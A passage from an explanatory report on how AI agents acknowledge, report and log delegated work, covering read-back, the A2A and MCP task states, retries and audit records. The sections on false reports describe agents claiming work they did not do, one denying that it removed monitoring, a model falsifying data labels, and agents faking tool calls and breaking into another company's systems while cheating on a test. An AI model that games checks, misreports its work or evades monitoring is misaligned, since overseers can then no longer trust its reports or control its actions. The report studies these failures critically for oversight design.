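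The 10% figure is a share of complaints, not of tasks, so it doesn't show that false reports are rarer than the 37% of reports that Yang and colleagues found in SWE-chat. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks and misreport 50 of them. Users notice and complain about ten of the false reports, and make another 90 complaints about slowness. False reports then make up 10% of complaints but occur in 5% of tasks. If the company fixed the slowness, false reports would make up 100% of complaints without becoming more common.

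Mittal and colleagues found direct evidence that complaints are a poor guide to how often failures occur. They showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures and asked whether they had encountered each one. The ranking of failures by number of Reddit complaints had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by share of users who had encountered them. Excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit complaints, but 13 of the 16 people asked had encountered them. Exposure of private information made up 2.5%, but only 1 of the 14 people asked had encountered it.

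Complaints probably understate how often agents make false reports, because users who believe a false report have no reason to complain. People in the survey tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice.

The other two studies can't be compared directly either. Yang and colleagues counted reports containing any unfaithful claim, from ordinary sessions of many kinds. Smyth and colleagues counted runs of five deliberately demanding tasks in which agents misrepresented which files they had read. They also cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misbehaviour. That figure is again a share of detected problems, not of all sessions. This evidence comes mainly from software work and document review, so it does not show how often agents would falsely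 report completing other tasks, such as cancelling a laptop order.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies now test their own models for false completion reports and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In coding tasks selected to provoke dishonesty, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for instance by reporting actions or checks that had not happened. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions it normally uses to discourage such deception. The ratios show that the newer model improved on the older one, but not how often its users will receive a false report.

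OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised a minor flag on 13.6% of tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exaggerated claims of success are a common kind of minor flag, but the percentages include other behaviour, so they are not rates of false reporting.

Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions in which its own staff had used Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the system card, reports that in these sessions the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the same card, which also covers Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs in OverclaimBench,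 so a low rate of dishonesty in one test evidently does not guarantee a low rate in another.

False reporting can now affect whether a company releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". In some tests, it did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent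 had wrongly denied removing monitoring.

### Why agents report work they have not done

Some false reports come from treating a partial check as a complete one. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent repaired a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. The best evidence for this cause is the 56 claims in which agents treated a limited step as proof of a further result, because the records show both what the agents checked and what they left untested.

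In OverclaimBench, some agents given a single flawed proof to check restated the faulty step in its correct form and then reported that they had verified every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that the agents recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version in the file. A mistaken inference is a less convincing explanation when an agent claims to have read a whole file but received none of it.

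A false report can also start with a sub-agent. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They ran six models 600 times with sub-agents forbidden and 600 times with sub-agents required. Sub-agents helped the agents cover more files, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%.

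The experiment doesn't show whether the sub-agents made false claims or the orchestrators failed to notice files that nobody had opened. Unchecked relaying also can't be the main cause of overclaiming in general, because in the original test, where agents could choose whether to delegate, the three GPT-5.6 models never used sub-agents and still misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

Training may encourage false reports in all these situations. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader is given only the final report, a confident false claim can score as high as finished work, and higher than an honest admission that the work is incomplete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.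 In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, so their results suggest that its effect did not extend to tasks that are possible but tedious. Smyth and colleagues offer another possible explanation: if the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training would not have taught them to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had finished. They did not test whether training caused the overclaiming. GPT-6 Astra's better results followed changes to OpenAI's grading, which is consistent with rewards affecting overclaiming, but OpenAI changed other parts of the training at the same time.

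A false report is deceptive only if the agent has information that contradicts it and intends the report to mislead. Smyth and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their definition, so even their highest rates do not measure deception.

More telling evidence comes from tests in OpenAI's system card by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. It falsified no labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At its earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the explanation probably made a difference. But the model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in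 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, so Apollo treats the low rates as weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception when it monitored its models for the system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, but it did find that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a developer asked it to in standing instructions. In that case, the false report originates with the developer.

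The clearest sign of concealment in this evidence comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read those transcripts and were trying out ways to tamper with them. FaithDetector and OverclaimBench both judge an agent's report by its recorded tool calls, so an agent that can forge those records could pass either check.

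## What should an acknowledgement confirm?

If the purchasing manager tells an agent to cancel the old laptop order and the agent answers "OK", she can't tell whether it has received her message, agreed to do the work or already done it. An acknowledgement is useful only if she knows which of these it confirms. The table lists six levels of acknowledgement in the order they normally occur.

| Level | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
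|---|---|---|---|
| Received | "Message 17 received." | The message reached the receiving program | Whether the agent will understand it or act on it |
| Read back correctly | "Cancel order 4471 by Friday." | The agent had the right content at that moment | Whether it will keep to it |
| Accepted or refused | "I will do this," or "I have no access to the ordering system." | The agent's stated decision | Whether an agent that accepts is able to do the work |
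| Started | "I sent the cancellation request at 14:02." | The agent reports that work is under way | Whether the work will finish in time |
| Finished | "Order 4471 is cancelled." | The agent reports that the work is over | Whether the report is true |
| Independently verified | A dated confirmation from the supplier | Someone other than the agent confirms the result | Whether that evidence is accurate and covers the whole requirement |

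The first five levels rely on replies from the agent or the program that runs it, so an agent that falsely reports finishing a task could also falsely report starting one. Only the last level uses outside evidence, and collecting that evidence is separate from acknowledging an instruction.

Designers of software agents drew most of these distinctions long before agents ran on language models. In the request protocol of FIPA (2002), a standards body for software agents, the receiver either agrees or refuses, and if it agrees, it must later report failure or completion. The receiver can skip the agreement if the job is quick. It can also reply "not-understood" at any point, but the protocol has no read-back, so an agent that misreads a request without noticing will agree to it.

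### Read-back in air traffic control

In aviation, a controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller compares the repetition with the original. According to Marasa (2009), pilots flying under instrument rules must read back every instruction or clearance, and a controller who hears a discrepancy must look into it.

AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* describes a read-back in which one missing word changes the route. The controller clears a pilot for a departure procedure called HURCN TWO, but the pilot leaves out "TWO" when reading it back. HURCN alone is a point on the map, so the read-back means flying straight to it, without the procedure's intermediate points or altitude restrictions. The controller has to correct this before the aircraft leaves the ground. If the pilot had only said "roger", the controller would have had no route to check.

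Read-back is good at exposing errors that change the words, such as a wrong altitude, a missing condition or a reply from the wrong aircraft. It also lets controllers hear their own slips repeated. It is weaker against misunderstandings that leave the words intact. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, in which a crew took "number one", a message about the order of departure, for permission to enter the runway. Read-back can miss this kind of mistake because a pilot can repeat the message correctly while misunderstanding it.

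Pilots rarely read instructions back incorrectly. In recordings from American control towers in the 1990s, they did so at most 1% of the time, but controllers left about 40% of the errors uncorrected. In later recordings from approach control, which handles aircraft near airports, pilots made errors 6% of the time, and controllers left 92% of them uncorrected. Different methods of analysis may explain much of the gap.

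At the earlier rates, 10,000 read-backs would contain up to 100 errors, and controllers would correct about 60 of them. At the later rates, they would contain 600 errors, and controllers would correct only 48. Either way, many errors were audible on the radio and nobody corrected them. A read-back protects against errors only if someone compares it carefully with the instruction, which is hard to do for hours when nearly every read-back is right.

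### Automatic read-back checking

Researchers have tried to strengthen the comparison by adding a language model as a second check. Deng and colleagues' system, SCOPE, combines an existing language model with a small trained classifier. For each exchange, SCOPE retrieves examples with similar instructions and various kinds of read-back, then has the model compare the intended action and key details before classifying the exchange. The classifier helps SCOPE recognise exchanges that fit no known category. SCOPE classified exchanges with 91.05% accuracy and corrected 96.63% of the faulty read-backs. The test conversations were partly artificial, so its performance in a working control room could differ.

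In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which errors models miss. They wrote 1,000 read-backs, 100 for each of ten types. Seven types contained an error, such as a wrong altitude, another aircraft's call sign or a missing condition. The other three were correct, although some had filler words or unusual number formats.

Without examples or special training, six models each judged 71% to 79% of the read-backs correctly. That is a poor result, because 70% of the read-backs contained errors, so rejecting every one would have scored 70%. With aviation rules and examples in the prompt, the best of four models reached 90%. Three small models trained for the task reached 93% to 95%. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

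Missing conditions were harder for the models to catch than wrong values or call signs. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but they allow the climb at different times. The models tended to treat the condition as a detail of the instruction. In a related test on 500 real instructions, four models given no examples extracted only 19% of the conditions exactly, which rose to 59% when they were given a few. The scoring was strict, so some misses were conditions a model had found but with the wrong start or end point.

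A model that compares the manager's "Do not place an order until I approve" with "Place an order for 200 laptops" might give too much weight to the matching number and product, and too little to the condition "until I approve". A checking program should compare each condition separately rather than request a single verdict on the whole message.

### Can an agent repeat a rule and still break it?

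A correct read-back shows that the agent had the rule in its context when it replied, but not that it will obey the rule. In the staged inbox experiment, one agent evidently still had some version of the rule, because it asked the user to confirm a deletion, but it called the delete tool at the same time.

A read-back also goes out of date. If the sub-agent repeats the prohibition on Monday and the program compacts the sub-agent's conversation on Wednesday, the summary may omit both the prohibition and the read-back. Just before an action that is hard to undo, the program should supply the rule's original wording again, and the agent should read it back.

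Neither Chang and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested whether agents follow instructions better after reading them back. Their models judged what pilots had said. A direct test would give agents identical handoffs, ask half the agents for a read-back and count the broken requirements in each group. It would also have to separate two possible benefits. A read-back lets someone correct a mistake, and it places a fresh copy of the rule next to the agent's next decision, where rules fared better in the compaction experiments. The case for read-back is therefore much stronger as a way to check that agents received an instruction correctly than as a way to check that they will follow it.

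Even as a check on transmission, a read-back can fail in a chain of agents. A controller compares the read-back with their own instruction, but an orchestrator compares it with a handoff it wrote, which may already differ from the original instruction. If the handoff says "Cancel laptop order 4471" and the sub-agent repeats it, the orchestrator will find no error, even though the handoff left out the Friday deadline.

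Stojanovska and colleagues recorded a case in which a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, but the orchestrator asked its sub-agent about a song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015 for the song. Reading its instruction back word for word would not have exposed the error unless someone compared the read-back with the user's question. In the laptop case, the sub-agent's read-back should likewise go to the manager, or to a program that holds her original message.

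The wording of a read-back matters too. A program can check a verbatim copy by simple comparison, but a copy conceals any difference in interpretation. "No more than £900 each" looks the same whether the agent takes it to include VAT or not. A restatement brings such choices into the open:

> I will cancel order 4471 by 17:00 on Friday. I will look for 200 laptops at no more than £900 each, including VAT. I will not place an order until you approve it.

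The manager never mentioned an order number, a time of day or VAT, and she can now correct all three before the agent acts on them. An agent could send the exact copy to the checking program and show her the restatement.

### Task states in A2A and MCP

Agents from different companies need a shared vocabulary for acknowledgements. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so it depends on the states that agent reports. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine such states.

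The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Normally the agent's program calls a tool and waits for the result. MCP's *Tasks* specifies an extension that lets the server running the tool instead return a task identifier, which the program uses to check progress later. A task has only five possible states.

| A2A 1.0 state | Meaning in A2A | Nearest state in MCP Tasks |
|---|---|---|
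| Submitted | The receiver has acknowledged the task | None |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Working |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Input required |
| Authentication required | The agent needs proof of identity or access | None |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Completed, which can include a tool's error |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | Failed, for errors in the message protocol only |
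| Canceled | The task ended early through cancellation | Cancelled |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | None |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | None |

Neither list has a state for a correct read-back or for independent verification. A2A's "submitted" does not mean "accepted", because an agent can still reject a task later if it finds it can't or won't proceed. Developers who want a read-back have to put it in the text of a message and decide who will check it.

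A2A's default behaviour can also leave the sender without an early acknowledgement. A call that sends a message does not return until the task has ended or the agent needs something from the sender. An orchestrator that hands over the Friday cancellation this way might get no reply for an hour. Developers can instead ask for an immediate reply and then follow the task by checking its state, keeping a connection open or registering an address for updates. The receiving agent may also answer a simple request with a plain message without creating a task, so there is no state to follow.

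Of the nine states, "input required" could prevent the most misunderstandings. A sub-agent that finds two old laptop orders can stop and ask which one the manager means. But A2A does not make an agent notice that it lacks information, and a sub-agent that guesses can go straight from "working" to "completed".

MCP gives good evidence of receipt. The server must not return a task identifier until the task can be looked up, so an identifier shows that the server has stored the request. The "completed" state doesn't show that the instruction succeeded. If the cancellation tool returns an error because the laptops have already shipped, the task still counts as completed, with the error inside the result. The "failed" state covers only errors in the exchange of messages. A program that reads the state and ignores the result could report to the manager that a refused cancellation had gone through.

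### Why an acknowledged cancellation may not stop the work

Suppose the manager approves an order for 200 laptops and changes her mind a minute later, while the ordering tool is still running. The orchestrator sends a Model Context Protocol (MCP) request to cancel the task, and the server acknowledges it. According to the protocol, the server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task can continue as "working" and end as "completed", in which case the laptops are still ordered.

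*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) confirms that the version released in July 2026 works this way. In the previous version, from November 2025, the reply to a cancellation included the task's state. A2A still returns the task with its current state. FIPA's protocol required the receiver to say whether the cancellation had succeeded or failed.

MCP's looser rule has a practical justification. A server can't recall a request it has already sent to a supplier, and it may need time to find out whether the supplier can stop the order. An immediate acknowledgement lets the orchestrator carry on in the meantime, but treating it as confirmation that the work has stopped is risky.

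MCP also allows the client, here the orchestrator's program, to delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This saves memory, but without the task identifier the client can no longer look up the outcome. For a purchase, the orchestrator should keep the identifier and check the task's status until it reaches a final state. It should then check the order itself, because a task can end as "cancelled" after doing part of the work.

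Revoking the agent's access to the ordering system is more reliable than asking it to stop, as Yue's ignored messages to OpenClaw suggest. But revoking access would not cancel an order the supplier had already received.

### When the reply never arrives

A sender that gets no reply can't tell whether the request was lost, the receiver is still working, or the receiver finished and its reply was lost. More acknowledgements can't remove this uncertainty completely, as a puzzle called the two generals problem shows.

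Two armies can win only if they attack together, and their generals communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack alone, so he needs confirmation. The second general sends it but doesn't know whether it arrived, so she needs confirmation of her confirmation. The same problem arises for every later message.

No fixed number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange did guarantee one, and consider the shortest exchange that does. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the last message never reaches her. The generals could therefore have left that message out, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

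The manager's cancellation is easier because the sub-agent and the orchestrator don't have to act together. The sub-agent can cancel the order without knowing whether its reply will arrive. The request only has to get through at least once and take effect no more than once. Programs can usually achieve this by resending the request if no reply arrives before a timeout, with the same identifier on each copy so that the receiver recognises repeats.

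In the Friday cancellation example, the orchestrator sends message 17 at 15:00 on Thursday: "Cancel laptop order 4471 by Friday." The sub-agent gets the supplier's confirmation and replies at 15:02, but the reply never arrives. The orchestrator's timeout expires at 15:10.

If the orchestrator now reports failure, the manager will follow up on a cancellation that has already happened. If it assumes success, it will be right this time but wrong whenever the request itself was lost. It should send message 17 again with the same identifier. The sub-agent's program will find 17 in its list of handled messages and return the stored reply without repeating the cancellation. If the first request had been lost, the program would not find 17 in its list, and the sub-agent would do the work now. The orchestrator can therefore resend the message without first finding out whether the request or the reply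 was lost.

If the orchestrator gives the retry a new identifier, the receiver will treat it as a new instruction. Cancelling order 4471 twice would do little harm, although the ordering system might report that no such order is open, which the orchestrator might treat as a failure. A vaguer instruction, such as "cancel the open laptop order", could be more harmful, because a late retry might cancel the replacement order. If the manager had approved a purchase of 200 laptops at £900 each, a duplicate would cost another £180,000.

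In A2A, the sender creates the message identifier and the receiving server creates the task identifier. If no reply arrives, the orchestrator doesn't have the task identifier and can't query the task directly. But if it has an identifier for the conversation, it can list the conversation's tasks and look for message 17 in their histories.

An MCP client can't find a task if the reply containing its identifier goes missing. The server creates the identifier, all three of the extension's methods require it, and Vaswani notes that the 2026 version removed the method for listing tasks. Calling the tool again may repeat the action unless the tool can recognise a duplicate, for instance by accepting only one purchase per approval number.

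An identifier prevents duplicates only if the receiver keeps a list of the messages it has handled and that list survives a restart. The sub-agent also needs to use a stable identifier with the ordering system, or a retry at that step could still create a second order. Receivers need to check for repeated status updates too. Ghumare advises developers to expect them, because an A2A agent that gets no response to an update should send it again.

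Agents also create duplicates that message identifiers can't catch. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators often delegated the same question again straight after receiving an answer, even when the answer was correct. GPT-5 did so for up to 54% of the tasks in one set of questions. Repeating a search only wastes time, but delegating a purchase again could result in a second purchase, because the orchestrator would send a new message, probably with new wording and a new identifier. A limit of one purchase per approval number would catch these duplicates too.

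If every retry goes unanswered, the orchestrator should report the cancellation as unconfirmed, since it has no evidence that the cancellation succeeded or failed. It should report this early enough for the manager to telephone the supplier, for example by midday on Friday.

### Why refusals and failures need explicit replies

If an agent gets stuck and says nothing, the sender is as uncertain as if a message had gone missing. When the World Bank page was blocked, every message got through, but the block was mentioned only in the sub-agent's conversation.

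That was a single case, but Stojanovska and colleagues also compared results whenever a site refused access to a page. Agents working alone answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. Accuracy was 54% when an orchestrator had to delegate the question and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. An agent working alone sees the error and can try another source. Missing failure reports probably explain part of the gap, but distorted handoffs could also explain some of it.

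Telling sub-agents to report blocked pages had mixed results. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 43% to 51% with optional delegation and from 35% to 44% with compulsory delegation. Both scores were still far below the 89% it achieved alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell by eight or nine points in the same two settings. Each test used only 30 prompts, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

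Failure reports can still be useful despite these results, but only if the orchestrator receives them and has a better next step available. "I couldn't complete the task" does little to help it find that step. A more useful report would be "The ordering system refused access, I have changed nothing, and someone with purchasing rights can cancel the order", which identifies whom to ask and indicates that a retry by the same sub-agent will probably fail.

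When a website or an ordering system returns an error, the program can attach the error code to the sub-agent's reply without relying on the model. A refusal needs a state separate from failure, because an agent that declined a task may have changed nothing, whereas one that failed halfway may have left work to undo. A2A has separate "rejected" and "failed" states, but MCP Tasks has no state for refusal.

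### How much acknowledgement is worth the cost?

Each acknowledgement that an agent must wait for adds at least one round trip across the network. In *The Cost of Saying Hello*, Varshney (2026) measured how long these round trips take in the handshake, the exchange in which two programs connect and each learns what the other can do. With a simulated round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds, the older MCP handshake took 230 milliseconds over three round trips, the 2026 version took 122 milliseconds over two, and A2A took 61 milliseconds over one. When the other side waited two seconds before each response, these times rose to about six, four and two seconds.

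Varshney measured only the exchange before the first instruction, but waiting for acknowledgements of the instruction itself also adds delay. If four agents in a chain must each confirm receipt before the next step, a 50-millisecond delay for each confirmation adds about a fifth of a second. That hardly matters for a laptop order due on Friday, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of short calls. A read-back takes longer than a receipt because a model has to write it and something has to check it.

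The three-sentence read-back for the laptop order would take well under 100 tokens. By comparison, a list of 200 tools in MCP took 15,618 tokens in Varshney's measurements, before the agent had read any of its task. An orchestrator that collects read-backs from dozens of sub-agents could still fill its context with them, so it is better for a separate program to compare them and pass on only the mismatches.

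The manager's attention is the scarcest resource. If she has to approve every read-back, she may soon approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. The air traffic recordings give some reason to expect this, since nearly all the read-backs were correct and trained controllers missed many errors. With 50 read-backs a day and errors in 1% of them, she would see an average of one error every two days.

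Developers can reduce the load by matching the acknowledgement to the risk. A program can send and check receipts for every message, since nobody has to read them. Read-backs make sense for instructions that contain a limit, a deadline or a prohibition, and a program can first compare each one with the original instruction. The manager should see the cases where the program finds a mismatch or the agent had to interpret her words, and she should approve any action that is hard to reverse. For the laptops, that might mean one read-back at the start and one request for approval, showing the supplier, the quantity and the full price, before the agent can place the order.

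## What should a log of delegated instructions record?

An investigator checking whether an agent followed an instruction must first work out which of the agent's actions belonged to that instruction. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, proved that ordinary logs don't always make this possible. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. In their example, one agent works under two delegations at once, and its log contains six actions. Each action has a trace identifier, a label that tracing software gives to events that led to one another.

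| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read from Slack | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read from Confluence | B |
| 5 | Posted to Slack | B |
| 6 | Wrote a file in Drive | A |

Delegation 1 might cover events 1, 3 and 6, and delegation 2 the rest, so that each delegation matches a trace. But delegation 1 might instead cover events 1, 2 and 5. Mishra and Sharad suggest grouping the events by program as an alternative, but this produces the same groups as the traces. The slip doesn't affect their argument, because six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each covers at least one.

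The log is identical under both divisions, but the difference between them matters if the file in event 1 is confidential. In the first division, the agent read the file for one task and posted to Slack for another. In the second, it did both under the same delegation, so an investigator would have more reason to check whether the post leaked the file.

### Why the log can't settle the question

Mishra and Sharad describe a set of recorded events by the details of each event, such as the agent, the time and the outcome, and by which events led to others. What's missing is a record of which delegation each event belongs to, which they call R_auth. They state that if the recorded details don't encode the delegation, two different assignments of events to delegations can produce exactly the same log.

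To prove it, they treat logging as a function F that takes in everything that happened and returns only what the log keeps:

`F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)`

If a log has at least two events and there are two delegations, the events can be divided between the delegations in more than one way, with each delegation assigned at least one event. R_auth does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so F returns the same log for each of these assignments, and no analysis of that log can recover which one was real.

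The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the log leaves out the delegation, so its importance depends on how often real logs do this. The sample audit entry in Microsoft's toolkit for agents, for instance, relies on a trace identifier to link it to other events. But the problem disappears if an agent has only one delegation at a time, or if a developer starts a separate agent with its own identity for each delegation. An investigator can also rule out some assignments, such as those that place an action before its delegation.

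The purchasing manager would have this problem if she had also asked the same agent to buy ten laptops for new staff. A log entry that recorded only a laptop order wouldn't show which instruction the agent was following, and only one of them prohibited ordering.

### Four requirements for tracing a delegation

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a log from which an investigator can retrieve everything an agent did under a delegation:

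- Every recorded action carries a delegation identifier, a label that shows under which delegation the agent took it.
- The log records delegations separately from traces, because one delegation can cover unconnected actions and one trace can include actions under several delegations.
- When an agent delegates part of its work, the log links the new delegation to its parent, so that an investigator can retrieve a delegation together with all its descendants.
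- Logs from different programs describe actions in a shared vocabulary, which needs at least "read", "write", "share" and "invoke".

Labelling each action with a session number doesn't meet these requirements, though it would be simpler. An orchestrator and its sub-agents often run in separate sessions, and a retry can start another, so one delegation can have several session numbers. A session number also can't show that one agent's authority came from another's. If the manager's agent searched for suppliers in session 81 and its sub-agent cancelled the old order in session 82, someone who looked up session 81 would miss the cancellation.

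A field for the delegation identifier isn't enough if the agent can write anything in it. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway, a separate program, between the agent and its tools. The gateway creates the identifier, ties it to a person or service whose identity it has checked, and attaches it to every tool call. If the gateway can't find a delegation for a call, it marks the call as unbound, because an empty field could also mean that data had gone missing.

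The overhead was small in a trial with about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Answering typical questions about a delegation took one to three search operations instead of six to 14. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to be higher in a large system.

The gateway can't record actions that bypass it, and it can't determine whether an instruction permitted an action. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks an agent for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, but then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. An investigator can find all four actions by their shared delegation identifier, but also needs the wording of the request to judge whether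 the user had asked for anything involving pay.

### Four types of record

The architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz covers both the wording and the authority, in four types of record.

| Record | Contents | Example from the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals, and messages between agents | The manager's message and the orchestrator's handoff |
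| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | The request to cancel order 4471 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and with what limits | The sub-agent's access to the ordering system until Friday |
| Change of authorisation | The permission before and after, the cause of the change and the person or agent responsible | The manager's approval of a purchase |

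Keeping interactions and delegations separate is useful because an agent's instructions may not match its permissions. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample delegation record, an agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email that lasts 29 minutes, but the record does not include the task. A delegation record for the laptop order would therefore look normal even if the Friday deadline had been lost in the handoff. An investigator would have to compare the two interaction records to find the omission.

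All records from one workflow share a trace identifier, and each refers to an earlier event that led to it. The sample action record also lists the chain of people and agents through whom authority passed. If the manager gives the same agent two jobs, both chains contain the same two names, so an investigator would have to tell the jobs apart by the other identifiers. Mishra and Sharad recommend a separate delegation identifier, which would make this easier.

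Kuehlewind and Birkholz use a flight booking to explain why the user's side, the agent and the outside service should each keep their own records. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault.

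If each party records what it received and what it sent, an investigator can look for the agent that received a request for a cheap flight and passed on something else. A record kept only by the user's agent would be much weaker evidence, because the agent that changed the request could also misreport it. The airline's record of the request it received doesn't depend on another agent's account. If the agency's record of what it sent doesn't match the airline's record, the investigator knows where to look but not which record is wrong.

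*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle within one system. The agent writes its own account, while three separate programs record its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another program compares the agent's account with their records and scores how well they match.

### How the proposed formats compare

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed format for individual records. It has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. One field shows whether the program wrote the record before, during or after the action. If a gateway refuses to place the laptop order because the manager hasn't approved it, a record written beforehand is evidence that the gateway refused before any order went out.

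The table compares this format with the other two proposals.

| Information | Mishra and Sharad | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on whose behalf the agent acted | Required | Included in the sample action record | No dedicated field |
| Delegation behind an action | Required identifier | Chain of names and a reference to an earlier event | Session number |
| Parent delegation | Optional identifier | Reference to an earlier event | Reference to the session of a parallel branch |
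| Wording of the instruction | Left out | Interaction record, with the option of registering only a hash | Hash only |
| Permission in force | No dedicated field | Scope and expiry | Optional list of constraints |

None of the three formats fully covers the laptop order. Mishra and Sharad make the parent identifier optional, although their third requirement depends on some link between delegations. The parent record field in Sharif's format refers to the previous entry in the same session, not to the delegation that gave an agent its authority. An investigator could use that field to reconstruct the sequence of events, but not to find out who authorised them.

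Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture and Sharif's format are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Neither is an adopted standard, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe the field names in their examples as placeholders. Kuehlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on common audit records for agents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, though both drafts have had new versions since. A company that builds its logs around either draft should expect the fields to change.

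### A sample record for the laptop order

The sample record below combines the proposals and adds fields for the requirements and acknowledgements. It covers the cancellation, which the orchestrator delegated to a sub-agent. The manager's side, the orchestrator, the sub-agent and the ordering system would each supply part of the record, and the delegation identifier would link the parts.

| Field | Entry |
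|---|---|
| Principal | Purchasing manager |
| Original instruction | Version 1, Monday 09:00: "Cancel the old laptop order by Friday. Find a supplier for 200 laptops at no more than £900 each. Do not place an order until I approve." |
| Requirements derived from it | (1) Cancel order 4471 by 17:00 on Friday. (2) Find a supplier for 200 laptops at £900 or less each, VAT not specified. (3) Place no order before the manager approves. |
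| Delegation identifier | L-2 |
| Parent delegation | L-1, from the manager to the orchestrator |
| Sender and recipient | Orchestrator to ordering sub-agent |
| Handoff | Message 17, Thursday 15:00: "Cancel laptop order 4471 by Friday." |
| Requirements in the handoff | 1 |
| Deadline | Friday 17:00 |
| Permission | Cancel and place orders until Friday 17:00 |
| Actions | 15:01: cancellation request for order 4471 |
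| Acknowledgements | 15:02: sub-agent reports completion, but the reply is lost. 15:10: orchestrator resends message 17 and receives the stored reply. |
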